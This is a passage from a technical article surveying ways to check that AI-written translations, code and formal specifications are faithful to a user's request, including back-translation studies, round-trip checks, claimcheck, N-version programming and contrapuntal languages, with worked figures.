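| Highlighted errors | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanation by a language model | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Highlighting did not significantly improve accuracy, which is unsurprising because it marked Spanish words that participants could not read. The other three aids all helped. The group using question tables had the highest final accuracy, but it had also done best without help. Back-translation improved accuracy slightly more, by 11.3 percentage points compared with 10.6 for the tables, and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore does not show that the tables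 are better than a plain back-translation.

Participants who read an explanation changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 13.3% of decisions, compared with 7.2% for back-translation and 7.8% for question tables. Yet participants rated all three aids equally helpful. The explanations came from Llama 3, which newer models have since surpassed, so explanations from a newer model might mislead people less often.

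### Good translations are easier to recognise

Without help, participants judged 73.3% of the safe translations correctly but only 50.9% of the faulty ones, which is about chance. Back-translation improved both figures, but participants still approved 38% of the faulty translations. Some of these may have been less clear-cut, since the bilingual annotators agreed unanimously about the safe translations but their average agreement on the faulty ones was 80%.

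As a rough calculation, suppose 100 of 1,000 translations are faulty and people judge them as accurately as in the experiment. With back-translation, they would approve about 725 of the 900 good translations and 38 of the 100 faulty ones. About 5% of the approved translations would then be faulty, compared with 7% if people had no help. In practice, people may become less attentive when faults are rare.

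Together, the three experiments suggest that back-translation helps people notice faults more than it helps them fix them. Zouhar's participants had to produce a better message in a language they did not know, whereas participants in the other two experiments only had to accept or reject translations. Zouhar's translations were also already good, averaging 4.19 out of 5, so there was little to improve. In contrast, half of the Spanish sentences contained a fault, and the hospital sentences included many difficult ones.

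The kind of fault matters too. Ki and colleagues made small changes to good Spanish translations, so most of the faulty ones were still fluent and easy to translate back. Real translations can be clumsy throughout, and then a reader has to guess which oddities come from the Spanish and which from the back-translation. Unlike most people, the doctors could also recognise a dangerous instruction from its content and knew which words in a sentence about antibiotics had to be right.

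### What carries over to code

Some of these findings are about how people read, so they will probably apply to English descriptions of programs. An explanation may well increase readers' confidence more than their accuracy, and they may approve too many faulty programs. The percentages will not transfer. All three experiments used short texts, while a description of a large program has to be long or selective. Experiments in which people judge code are a better guide to the size of these effects.

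Brislin's "amigo" problem is more serious with code. If the agent translates "has not paid" as `paid = 0`, a back-translator may well describe the query as selecting "customers who have not paid". This matches the owner's request, but she cannot see from it that the query leaves out Ben, who has paid part of his bill, or includes Dev, whose bill is not yet due. A useful description would be longer than the request: "This selects customers whose recorded payments are exactly £0, even if their bills are not due yet. It skips anyone whose payment field is blank." A close match is a good sign in Brislin's procedure, but with a language as exact as SQL, it may mean that the back-translator has left out details the owner needed to see.

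The question-and-answer method would need a change for the same reason. AskQE takes its questions from the original, so they would not cover part payments, which the owner's request does not mention. For code, a model should also take questions from the program, such as "What happens to a customer who has paid £60 of £100?" If the request does not contain the answer, the agent has a question for the owner.

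The repair flaw should also carry over to code, which gives the back-translator more clues to the intended meaning. Programmers name things after their purpose and write comments about what the code should do. A faulty query called `customers_who_have_not_paid` contains the words of the request, much as "tat" survived translation into Portuguese and back. An agent that explains its own code has already read the request, so it is not a blind back-translator. The flaw also has worse consequences in code, because a database runs a faulty query as written.

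With code, though, someone can test the back-translation by running the program. If, according to the description, the query skips customers with a blank payment field, the agent can add such a customer to a copy of the records and show the owner whether the name appears on the list.

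## Round-trip checks on code and specifications

A round-trip check tries to test a whole translation, whereas adding one customer to a copy of the records tests only one sentence of a description. It also tries to do this without a person, by having a program or another model compare the original with the version that comes back. For human languages, that comparison is always a judgement about two texts, but for code and logic, a program can run both versions on the same inputs and can sometimes prove that they agree on every input.

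The errors a round-trip check can find depend on which two texts it compares. Some of the best-known methods compare two programs or two formulas without comparing either to the user's request.

### From code to English and back

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, started from existing code. They showed a language model a few lines of a Python file and asked for a description of at most 128 characters. Then they deleted the lines and had the same model write them again, using the description and the rest of the file. If the tests still passed, the round trip counted as correct. For a piece of code x, the score is

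RTC(x) = the average of sim(x, x̂) over all descriptions and all rebuilt versions x̂,

where sim is 1 if the rebuilt version passes the tests and 0 if it does not.

In one example, a function skips items it has recently encountered. The deleted lines remove the oldest item from its memory, but only when the memory is full. The model wrote three descriptions of these lines. One included the condition about the full memory, and the code rebuilt from it passed. Another omitted the condition and the third was wrong, so the score was 1/3.

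A model can also pass without a useful description. If the file contains an empty function called `is_palindrome`, the name may be all it needs. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeated the second half of the trip with the uninformative comment "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the result:

lift(x) = RTC(x) − (the score with the uninformative comment).

On the HumanEval programming problems, the best of the seven models tested scored 40.2%. About a quarter of that score came from the surrounding code alone, and the remaining 30.4 points were the lift.

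The method was meant to rank models without new handwritten test problems, and it worked. Its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the models' ordinary results on HumanEval. But it does not check whether code does what the user intended, because an accurate description of faulty code includes the fault, and code rebuilt accurately from that description reproduces it.

The tests are also a weak way to decide whether two programs do the same thing. When Allamanis and colleagues deleted code fragments from open-source projects, about 40% of the deletions did not change the test results, even though the tests ran those lines. They excluded these fragments from the evaluation. A user who relies on a project's tests will not usually know which lines could be deleted without making a test fail.

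### Clover's six checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) checks three texts for each program against one another: the code, a formal contract in Dafny and an English description. It checks every pair in both directions, which makes six checks. The formal contract makes one of these exact, because Dafny's verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. In each of the other five, GPT-4 writes a new version of one text from another, and Clover compares it with the original. It compares programs by running them on five inputs, contracts by having Dafny prove them equivalent, and descriptions by asking GPT-4 whether they mean the same.

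Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and 240 faulty variants, all of which Dafny's verifier accepted. Clover accepted none of the faulty variants. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when each check had one attempt, and 52 when one success in ten attempts was enough.

The individual checks differed a lot on the 60 variants whose only fault was a contract that was too loose. With ten attempts, writing a new contract from the description and comparing the two contracts in Dafny exposed all 60. Translating the contract into English and comparing the two descriptions exposed only 13. GPT-4 tended to accept a pair of descriptions unless they contradicted each other, and a loose contract leaves something out but seldom contradicts anything. However, the Dafny comparison also rejected seven of the correct programs, mostly because GPT-4 had written invalid Dafny.

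Clover's perfect record on the faulty variants is weaker evidence about ordinary requests, because the method requires a description that determines a single output for every input. A request like "Remove the duplicates" doesn't do this, so somebody has to resolve the ambiguity before Clover can start. The checks can be useful once that is done. In a collection of programs written by other researchers, 33 met Clover's conditions. Clover rejected nine of these, and six of the nine had real faults.

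### Formalizing twice

Most requests come with neither code nor a contract. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a method that needs only the original text:

1. A model translates the text into a logical formula.
2. A model translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original.
3. A model translates that English into a second formula, again without seeing anything else.
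4. A solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If it proves that there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the translation passes.

They applied it to 227 rules from Texas law, 150 on traffic and 77 on hunting and fishing. The formulas for each subject had to share a fixed vocabulary so that the solver could compare them.

With Claude Opus 4.6, 115 of the 227 rules passed at the first attempt. When a rule failed, the model looked for the first step that had changed the meaning, repaired it and redid the later steps. After up to three repairs, 194 rules passed. With GPT-5.2, the number of rules that passed rose from 143 to 184 out of 226. GPT-5.2 identified the first step of the process as the source of the error nearly every time. When Claude did the diagnosis instead, 208 rules passed.

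Much of the improvement in these figures came from removing false alarms rather than from more faithful translations. Somebody would use the first formula, and repairing the second or third step doesn't change it. Claude located the fault in the first step in only 25% of its diagnoses for the traffic rules and 32% for the others.

Many of the failures were false alarms. One of the researchers judged 25 of the formulas against the original rules without seeing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. The formulas that passed were faithful more often, but with so few rules the difference could easily be chance. A round trip often fails only because a later step went wrong. This may happen partly because every back-translation rewords the original. *Evaluating Autoformalization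 Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) tested two models and found that rewording a statement without changing its meaning could change the formalization.

### The false fixed point

More seriously, a wrong formula can pass. Suppose a rule lets drivers overtake on the right only if the road is clear and wide enough for two lanes, and the first formula leaves out "clear". The back-translation then mentions only the width condition, the second formula repeats the omission, and the solver proves the two formulas equivalent. The translation has reached a false fixed point, where both formulas are wrong in the same way and another round trip would change nothing.

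A wrong first formula can pass without bad luck or a weak model, because the solver never receives the original rule. If the second and third steps were perfect, every first formula would pass, including one unrelated to the rule. As better models make those two steps more reliable, a pass will become weaker evidence that the first step was correct.

Passing can still be a useful sign, because some rules are hard to translate at every step. Amrollahi and colleagues found that the 26 rules they could not repair with at least one of the models often had nested conditions, exceptions, or limits that depended on something else. They also used a separate, smaller language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. It labeled the two unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the solver's check as for rules that passed. About 16% of the rules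 that passed also received one of these labels, though some of those labels are probably wrong because the comparison model is noisy on legal text.

An ambiguous requirement can pass a round-trip check. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, put 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine through the same kind of round trip, and all 64 passed. Yet when a model formalized each original requirement five times, 12 of the 64 produced formulas that were not equivalent. Two of the requirements gave alarm thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which threshold applies at exactly 200. Hall and Eiers do not make clear whether the round trip used the wording before or after they had clarified it. Either way, a round trip would have missed this ambiguity, because the first formula assigns 200 to one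 of the ranges, an accurate back-translation states that choice, and the second formula repeats it.

### Putting the request back into the comparison

A checker can avoid the false fixed point by comparing the back-translation with the request itself. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) does this with two calls to language models. The first model receives only the formal specification and describes its guarantees in English. The second, the judge, receives only the request and that description, and checks whether they express the same guarantees.

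One of their examples is the request "Removes the front element from the array a and returns the resulting array c." The Dafny contract has this postcondition:

`ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

In Dafny, a range includes its first position but not its last, so for the array [5,6,7] the contract requires [5,6], which leaves out the last element. The correct range, `a[1..]`, would give [6,7]. The contract looks right at a glance, and a verifier would accept a program that removed the wrong element. The first model described the result as "all elements except the last one", and the judge then rejected the contract because the request was to remove the first element.

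To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal specification, written in Dafny or in one of three languages for mathematical proofs (Lean, Isabelle and Rocq). They made most of the unfaithful pairs by introducing errors into faithful ones, for example by negating a theorem or changing a number. Because a judge could score well just by noticing which specifications look edited, they also used 1,029 controls, which are specifications edited without changing the meaning. One control merges the two conditions `x==Y` and `y==X` into `(x==Y) && (y==X)`. A prover confirmed that every Dafny and Lean control kept its original meaning.

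Each score in the table is the average of the percentage of faithful specifications that the method accepted and the percentage of unfaithful ones that it rejected. Guessing would score 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees the request and the specification | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
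| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second row is the fair comparison, since claimcheck's judge has the same list. The blind back-translation adds 4.2 to 6.0 points. A judge that can also see the specification does worse and rejects more of the faithful specifications, apparently because the extra text leads it to treat harmless differences as errors.

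The gain depends on the judge. Amster and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models, using the version in which the judge also sees the specification. For the weakest judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with its reasoning mode off, the score on Lean rose from 54.7 to 82.2. The strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 with a single call and no list. With the list, it did about as well as claimcheck in every language. The best current models may therefore gain little accuracy from a back-translation, at least on specifications this short. The English description would still help a person who cannot read Dafny, because a single call that answers yes or no gives them nothing to check.

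An older result is less favourable to round trips. Amster and colleagues report that in *Mathesis* (2025), a round trip had an F1 score of 0.65, while a judge that saw both texts scored 0.85. F1 combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The comparison used only one model, DeepSeek-V3, but its advantage over the claimcheck benchmark is that its Lean statements contained real mistakes made by a model and labelled by people.

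*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) used both kinds of judge to audit a textbook translated into Lean. One compared the Lean directly with the text, and the other compared the text with a blind back-translation.

### How many bad specifications get through

On Dafny, claimcheck accepted 91.7% of the faithful specifications and rejected 94.5% of the unfaithful ones. What its approval is worth also depends on how many specifications are unfaithful to begin with. Suppose that 20% are. This is a plausible figure, since the creators of one benchmark, whom Amster and colleagues cite, read their own specifications and found about a tenth too weak and a further sixth badly translated. Out of 1,000 specifications, the result would be:

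| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 734 | 66 | 800 |
| Unfaithful | 11 | 189 | 200 |
| Total | 745 | 255 | 1,000 |

Of the 745 accepted specifications, 11 (about 1.5%) are unfaithful, a large improvement on 20%. About a quarter of the rejected specifications are fine, so someone still has to check the rejected ones.

A filter with a higher average score can still let through more unfaithful statements. On Lean, the single call with the list rejected 95.9% of the unfaithful statements, compared with 88.4% for claimcheck. By the same calculation, 1.4% of the statements that the single call accepts would be unfaithful, compared with 3.2% for claimcheck. But the single call would also reject about 236 of the 800 faithful statements, compared with about 101 for claimcheck. That might be acceptable to someone who formalizes safety rules, but probably not to someone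 with thousands of routine contracts.

These percentages all come largely from errors that researchers planted, and natural errors may be harder to catch. In Isabelle and Rocq, more than four-fifths of the unfaithful statements are plain negations of the correct theorem, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defect in the benchmark. A translator would rarely make that mistake. For *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), two Lean experts analysed 100 model-written statements and separated slips in the formal language from cases where the model had misunderstood the problem before translating it. Most planted errors look like slips. Misunderstandings are more dangerous because they produce a coherent, plausible specification that answers a different request.

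*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve language models on real bugs from machine-written hardware designs and on bugs planted in the same designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and nine of 504 planted ones. A planted bug typically changes one visible symbol, whereas a real one sits in model-written code that looks right. If claimcheck also missed real errors three times as often as planted ones, it would accept 33 unfaithful specifications in the example above instead of 11, and their share of the accepted specifications would rise from 1.5% to 4.3%.

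### Rebuilding a program from its description

Specifications for whole programs are longer, and often nobody has written one. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) recovers one after the work is done. A model reads the conversation between a developer and a coding agent, along with the resulting code, and writes an English description of what the code is supposed to do. A second agent, which has seen neither the conversation nor the code, then tries to build the same change from the description. If it succeeds, the description presumably contains everything that matters.

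The rebuilt code gets a score out of 6:

score = 3 × (share of tests passed) + 2 × (share of conditions met) + alignment.

The tests come from commands in the original session. The conditions are statements about behaviour that a model extracted from the conversation, the code and the developer's summary. Alignment is 1 if another model judges that the rebuilt code fits the conversation, and 0 otherwise.

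Across 72 coding sessions at Meta, the average score was 5.06, and 54.4% of the rebuilt changes passed all three parts. When the second agent worked from the summaries developers had written for their reviewers, the average was 4.23. In one session, a developer had an agent rewrite a clean-up tool. The developer's summary did not distinguish between failing to read a record and failing to delete it, and the code rebuilt from it merged the two cases, did not compile, and scored 0.5. The recovered description stated the difference, and the code rebuilt from it scored 6.

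These scores are slightly inflated. Paltenghi and Chandra also ran the tests on the projects as they were before the change, and 58% passed, because many commands only check that the project still builds. The conditions were much stricter, and none of the projects met them before the change. Revising the weaker descriptions raised the average to 5.74. But the reviser could see the original code and the condition that had failed, and the method kept the best of up to four attempts, so some of that gain comes from luck or from fitting the description to the check.

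A good score shows that a description is complete, not that the code is what the developer wanted. Suppose a developer asks for pagination and the agent builds infinite scrolling, as happened in the logs that Tang and colleagues studied. An accurate description of the code mentions infinite scrolling, so the second agent builds it too, and the two programs match. The mismatch would be found only if one of the extracted conditions came from the original request, or if the developer read the description. Reading it is feasible, since the descriptions averaged about 7,000 characters, compared with about 42,000 for the code changes.

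*From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (2026) goes further by having developers start their changes in the English layer instead of the code. It, too, checks the layer by comparing which tests pass, because English and code cannot be compared directly.

### What a round trip can miss

The simplest way to pass a round-trip check is to copy the code into the description. Allamanis and colleagues warn that a model trained to score well on round trips could learn to repeat the code instead of describing it. Milder copying happens without such training. When Paltenghi and Chandra asked for descriptions that kept file names and snippets of code, the descriptions contained 63% of the distinctive terms in the original change, and the average score rose to 5.55. Short descriptions contained 24% of the terms and scored 4.81. The copied terms help an agent rebuild the code, but they don't help a person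 who cannot read it.

A back-translator that knows the request tends to read it into the specification. To measure this, Amster and colleagues showed the request to claimcheck's first model. The share of unfaithful specifications that the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while it accepted at least as many of the faithful ones. Names in the code can also prompt the silent repair that Brislin described. Clover removes this clue in some of its checks by renaming functions to `foo`.

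Descriptions also lose details that matter only when the program runs. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives a Java example in which the request is that, after an insertion into a list, the value at the chosen position "will be the inserted element". One translation compares the two values in a way that crashes if the value is null, Java's marker for a missing value. Its back-translation says that the element at that index "equals the inserted element", which is accurate except when the translation crashes. A model gave the match a perfect score. Liu and colleagues found the fault by running the translation on generated inputs.

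Sometimes a faithful translation preserves a mistake in the request. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a mathematical statement that put a false limit on the error of an approximation. The Lean version matched it exactly, so comparing the two could not reveal the problem, but a program that tested the statement with numbers found it. In the collection that contained this statement, the numerical check flagged 76 items, and reviewers found a defect in the source text of 37 of them. Everyday requests often have no mathematical fact to test against. If the owner of the small firm types "every customer who has paid" when she means the opposite, a perfect round trip returns her mistake, although rereading it may help her notice.

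Blinding the back-translator does not prevent correlated errors. If the agent takes "has not paid" to mean "has paid nothing", a blind back-translator will report exactly that, and a judge that reads the phrase the same way will find that the report matches the request. Paltenghi and Chandra saw signs of correlated errors when they had agents rebuild each program three times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between two failed attempts at the same program was 0.86, nearly as high as the 0.89 between two successful ones. The agents tended to fill a gap in the description with the same wrong guess. Repeating the round trip with the same model will not expose such a guess, so some researchers look for disagreement elsewhere, as Dai and colleagues do with formal languages they call contrapuntal.

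## Comparing several independent translations

Suppose an agent translates the owner's request into SQL ten times, starting afresh each time. Some of the queries will look different but mean the same thing, so a program groups them by meaning, either by running them on the same records or by having a solver prove them equivalent. Plurality voting then selects the largest group. Nobody has to read SQL, but the method works only if the translations tend to make different mistakes.

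### What agreement is worth

Suppose 1,000 requests have two possible readings each, and a translation picks the wrong one 20% of the time. If errors are independent, three translations are all right for 1,000 × 0.8³ = 512 requests and all wrong for 1,000 × 0.2³ = 8. They therefore agree on 520 requests and are wrong on 8 of those, or 1.5%.

Now suppose 100 of the requests contain a phrase that misleads every translator in the same way. On the other 900, each translation has an independent one-in-nine chance of being wrong, so a single translation is still wrong 20% of the time overall. All three translations are now correct for 900 × (8/9)³ ≈ 632 requests and all three are wrong for 100 + 900 × (1/9)³ ≈ 101.

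| Errors | One translation is wrong | Three agree and are wrong | Five agree and are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 requests mislead everyone | 20% | 14% | 17% |
| Always shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last two columns give the share of unanimous results that are wrong. In the second row, this share rises with more translators because the misleading requests still produce agreement every time, while on the other requests a stray error by one translator is more likely to break the agreement.

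### Programs that fail together

Engineers compared independent translations by human programmers long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Proponents assumed that the programs would fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of that assumption. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

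Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the probability that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ... (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is 1 minus P₀ (the probability that none fail) minus the probability that exactly one fails. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 126 joint failures in a million inputs. There were 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

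Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it does with the limited precision the programs had to use. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from an ambiguous specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They concluded only that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

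Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing their work. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reran the experiment with AI, giving the 1986 specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asking for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, these programs had 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected by chance, which is consistent with the original experiment. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can contain them if the triangle is long and flat.

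Majority voting still reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting could not remove a fault that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, none of them among today's best, on 224 contest problems. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote among five. That gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs' errors had been independent, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The models shared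 errors even though the problems were precisely stated. Everyday requests are often ambiguous, which probably gives models more chances to make the same mistake.

### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from different companies helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one public leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share high-confidence wrong answers, though that comparison covered only 46 questions.

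A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Giving weaker models an equal vote probably explains some of the gap, but the models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

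Amazon sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy, such as an airline's refund rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains that three language models translate each question and answer into logic, and a solver compares the translations. By default, the service approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the answer follows from the policy.

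In the tests, when the service required the translations to agree, it approved 1.8% of bad answers instead of 4.8%, and 14.9% of good answers instead of 28.0%. Bad answers therefore made up 5.6% of all approvals instead of 7.8%. Customers received fewer wrong approvals mainly because the service approved fewer answers, and each approval was only a little more trustworthy.

### Contrapuntal languages

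Dai and colleagues keep the same model but change the language it writes in. For the exercise about the last position at which a list decreases (-1 if it never does), they asked Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 specifications. The largest group, with eight, was too loose because it accepted -1 for any list. Only five specifications were faithful. Plurality voting therefore picks the wrong group here, and would probably do the same with a larger sample.

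A second formal language would not help much if it were just the first with different symbols, because the model could write the same formula in both. Dai and colleagues therefore look at a formula's tree, which shows how its parts nest inside one another. A structure-preserving translation swaps the labels in the tree one for one and keeps its shape. Two languages are **contrapuntal** for a request if:

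- each of them can express a faithful specification, and
- no structure-preserving translation turns a faithful specification in one into a faithful specification in the other.

The name comes from counterpoint in music, where independent melodies combine.

The rule "if a customer is overdue, send a reminder" could be written as `if_overdue(remind)` in a language with the constructs `if_overdue(...)` and `remind`. This is a tree with two parts. In a language with `if(..., ...)`, `overdue` and `remind`, the rule would be `if(overdue, remind)`, which has three parts, so relabelling can't make the two trees match. But if the second language also had `remind_if(...)`, someone could write `remind_if(overdue)`. This has the same shape as `if_overdue(remind)`, so the languages would no longer be contrapuntal.

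Nobody can check this definition directly, because it refers to the faithful specification that the method is trying to find. Dai and colleagues use a sample of the model's own attempts, right and wrong, in its place:

1. The model writes ten well-formed specifications, called seeds, in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers.
2. An algorithm cuts each seed's tree into fragments in two different ways. The fragments from one way of cutting become constructs of the first new language, and those from the other become constructs of the second. A solver chooses the cuts so that the seed has a different shape in each language.
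3. After adding each seed, the algorithm checks whether the constructs can recombine to give any seed the same shape in both languages. If so, it goes back and tries other cuts.
4. The model translates the request ten times into each language.
5. The solver looks for specifications in one language that it can prove equivalent to one in the other. The method accepts these, and if there are none, it leaves the request unresolved.

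The solver can compare the two languages exactly, because every construct abbreviates a piece of SMT-LIB. In the list exercise, both languages contained pieces of the faithful seeds that stop a specification from always accepting -1. The model used those pieces in both languages, and the faithful specifications matched.

### How much the languages help

Dai and colleagues tested the method on 161 short exercises from HumanEval+ and 175 harder contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the known right outputs and rejected the wrong outputs of every mutant. They compared the method with direct generation, plurality voting over 30 translations and the three-stage round trip.

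Accepted specifications were correct more often than with the best of these alternatives, by a relative 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench. These figures are averages over three model settings that differ a lot.

| Tasks | Model | Correct, best alternative | Correct, contrapuntal languages | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | GPT-5.4 mini | 35.6% (voting) | 43.5% | 22% |
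| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, reasoning off | 58.8% (voting) | 68.5% | 16% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, reasoning on | 70.6% (round trip) | 68.8% | −3% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 26.4% (voting) | 50.4% | 91% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, reasoning off | 43.7% (voting) | 55.6% | 27% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, reasoning on | 57.9% (voting) | 63.9% | 10% |

The gain shrinks as the alternatives get better, so it may be small for the strongest current models. But contrapuntal languages lead in all six settings when every task counts equally, regardless of how many specifications the method accepted for it. Their specifications also catch more bugs. Among accepted specifications that allowed the right outputs, those from contrapuntal languages rejected 98.6% of mutants on HumanEval+, compared with 92.8% for the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 96.2% and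 78.3%.

The choice of the two languages matters. When Dai and colleagues built each language from a random half of the seeds, without requiring different shapes, the share of correct specifications fell by a relative 15%. They also dropped the requirement that both languages can express every seed, so the experiment does not show which requirement matters more.

The method reduces correlated errors but does not eliminate them. On HumanEval+, two wrong specifications written directly in SMT-LIB had the same meaning 25.2% of the time, compared with 21.9% for two from different contrapuntal languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Dai and colleagues point out that both languages still come from the same seeds.

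The method often gives no answer. It accepted a specification for 29.8% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 8.8% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, compared with 73.3% and 48.8% for voting. Dai and colleagues defend this caution by noting that only 39.2% and 13.0% of tasks had any correct specification among the seeds, so voting must have accepted many wrong ones. But skipping hard tasks can also make a method look more accurate. Their voting accepts the largest group however small its lead, so a stricter vote might have closed part of the accuracy gap.

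The method used about 50,000 to 99,000 tokens (word fragments that models read and write) per task, 1.4 times as many as voting and 2.5 times as many as the round trip.

### When translations disagree

Disagreement between translations can be useful because it may mean that the request has two readings. One HumanEval exercise asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but does not say what to do if the first word is empty. Dai and colleagues obtained 22 valid specifications for it in SMT-LIB. The largest group, with 13, required the answer "yes" for an empty word, and a group of two required "no", so taking the majority answer would have hidden the ambiguity. In one contrapuntal language, eight of ten specifications required "no", while in the other all ten required "yes", so the answer would have looked settled to anyone who used only one of them.

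Amazon's service reports such disagreements to the developer by showing up to two competing interpretations and scenarios that illustrate how they differ, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends asking the user to clarify a question like "Can they take leave?", where "they" could be any type of employee.

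Some disagreements have causes other than the request. Someone may have described a term in the policy too vaguely, or one of the models may have made a mistake. The solver can also fail to detect a match. When Dai and colleagues had valid specifications in both languages but no match, the solver had left at least one comparison undecided in more than half of the cases, mostly because it ran out of time.

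If all the models tend toward the same reading of an ambiguous request, their translations may agree and the other reading may never appear. Liu and colleagues note that two different translations of an ambiguous sentence can both be faithful to it, so rejecting unfaithful translations does not settle which one the user meant.

### Wishes that nobody expressed

Translations can also agree because the target language cannot express a difference. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim a homework extension. If the policy has no term for a fake note, the service may mark the claim as valid. It will probably list the fake note as something it could not translate, which would warn a developer who reads that list.

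There is no such warning about a wish that never reached the request. Suppose the owner told Ada on the phone that she could pay in July, and did not write it down. Ada's bill is overdue and she has paid nothing, so every reading of "has not paid" puts her on the list. Call the intent that includes Ada I₁ and the intent that leaves her out I₂. If the owner would have typed the same request in both cases, and the records are the same, then for any set of translations T,

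P(T | I₁) = P(T | I₂).

Seeing the translations therefore does not change the odds between the two intents, even if a thousand of them agree. Models can predict wishes most people share, such as not emailing the same customer twice, but they have no information about this phone call. The owner may well remember it if she sees Ada's name before the emails go out.

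## Tests that show the user which reading was chosen

The owner of the small firm cannot read `paid = 0`, but she knows how she treats part payments, so she can answer a question about Ben: "He has paid £60 of his £100 bill. Should he get the email?" The agent can then run the query on Ben's record and check whether the result matches her answer.

A test consists of an input and the output the user expects for it. To find out which reading the user meant, the agent needs a distinguishing input, which gives different results under two readings, such as [1,2,3,2,4] for "remove duplicates". The input must also be simple enough for the user to work out the answer. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the 100th prime number as an example of an answer a user could not supply in a reasonable time.

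### Where the expected output comes from

A computer can generate a million inputs in seconds, but something then has to decide the right output for each one. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem, and language models struggle with it too. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 178 publications on tests that models write. In one analysis it cites, 85.5% of failed test runs failed because the program's output differed from the expected one. In another, the generated tests ran every statement of a program but contained no correct expected outputs.

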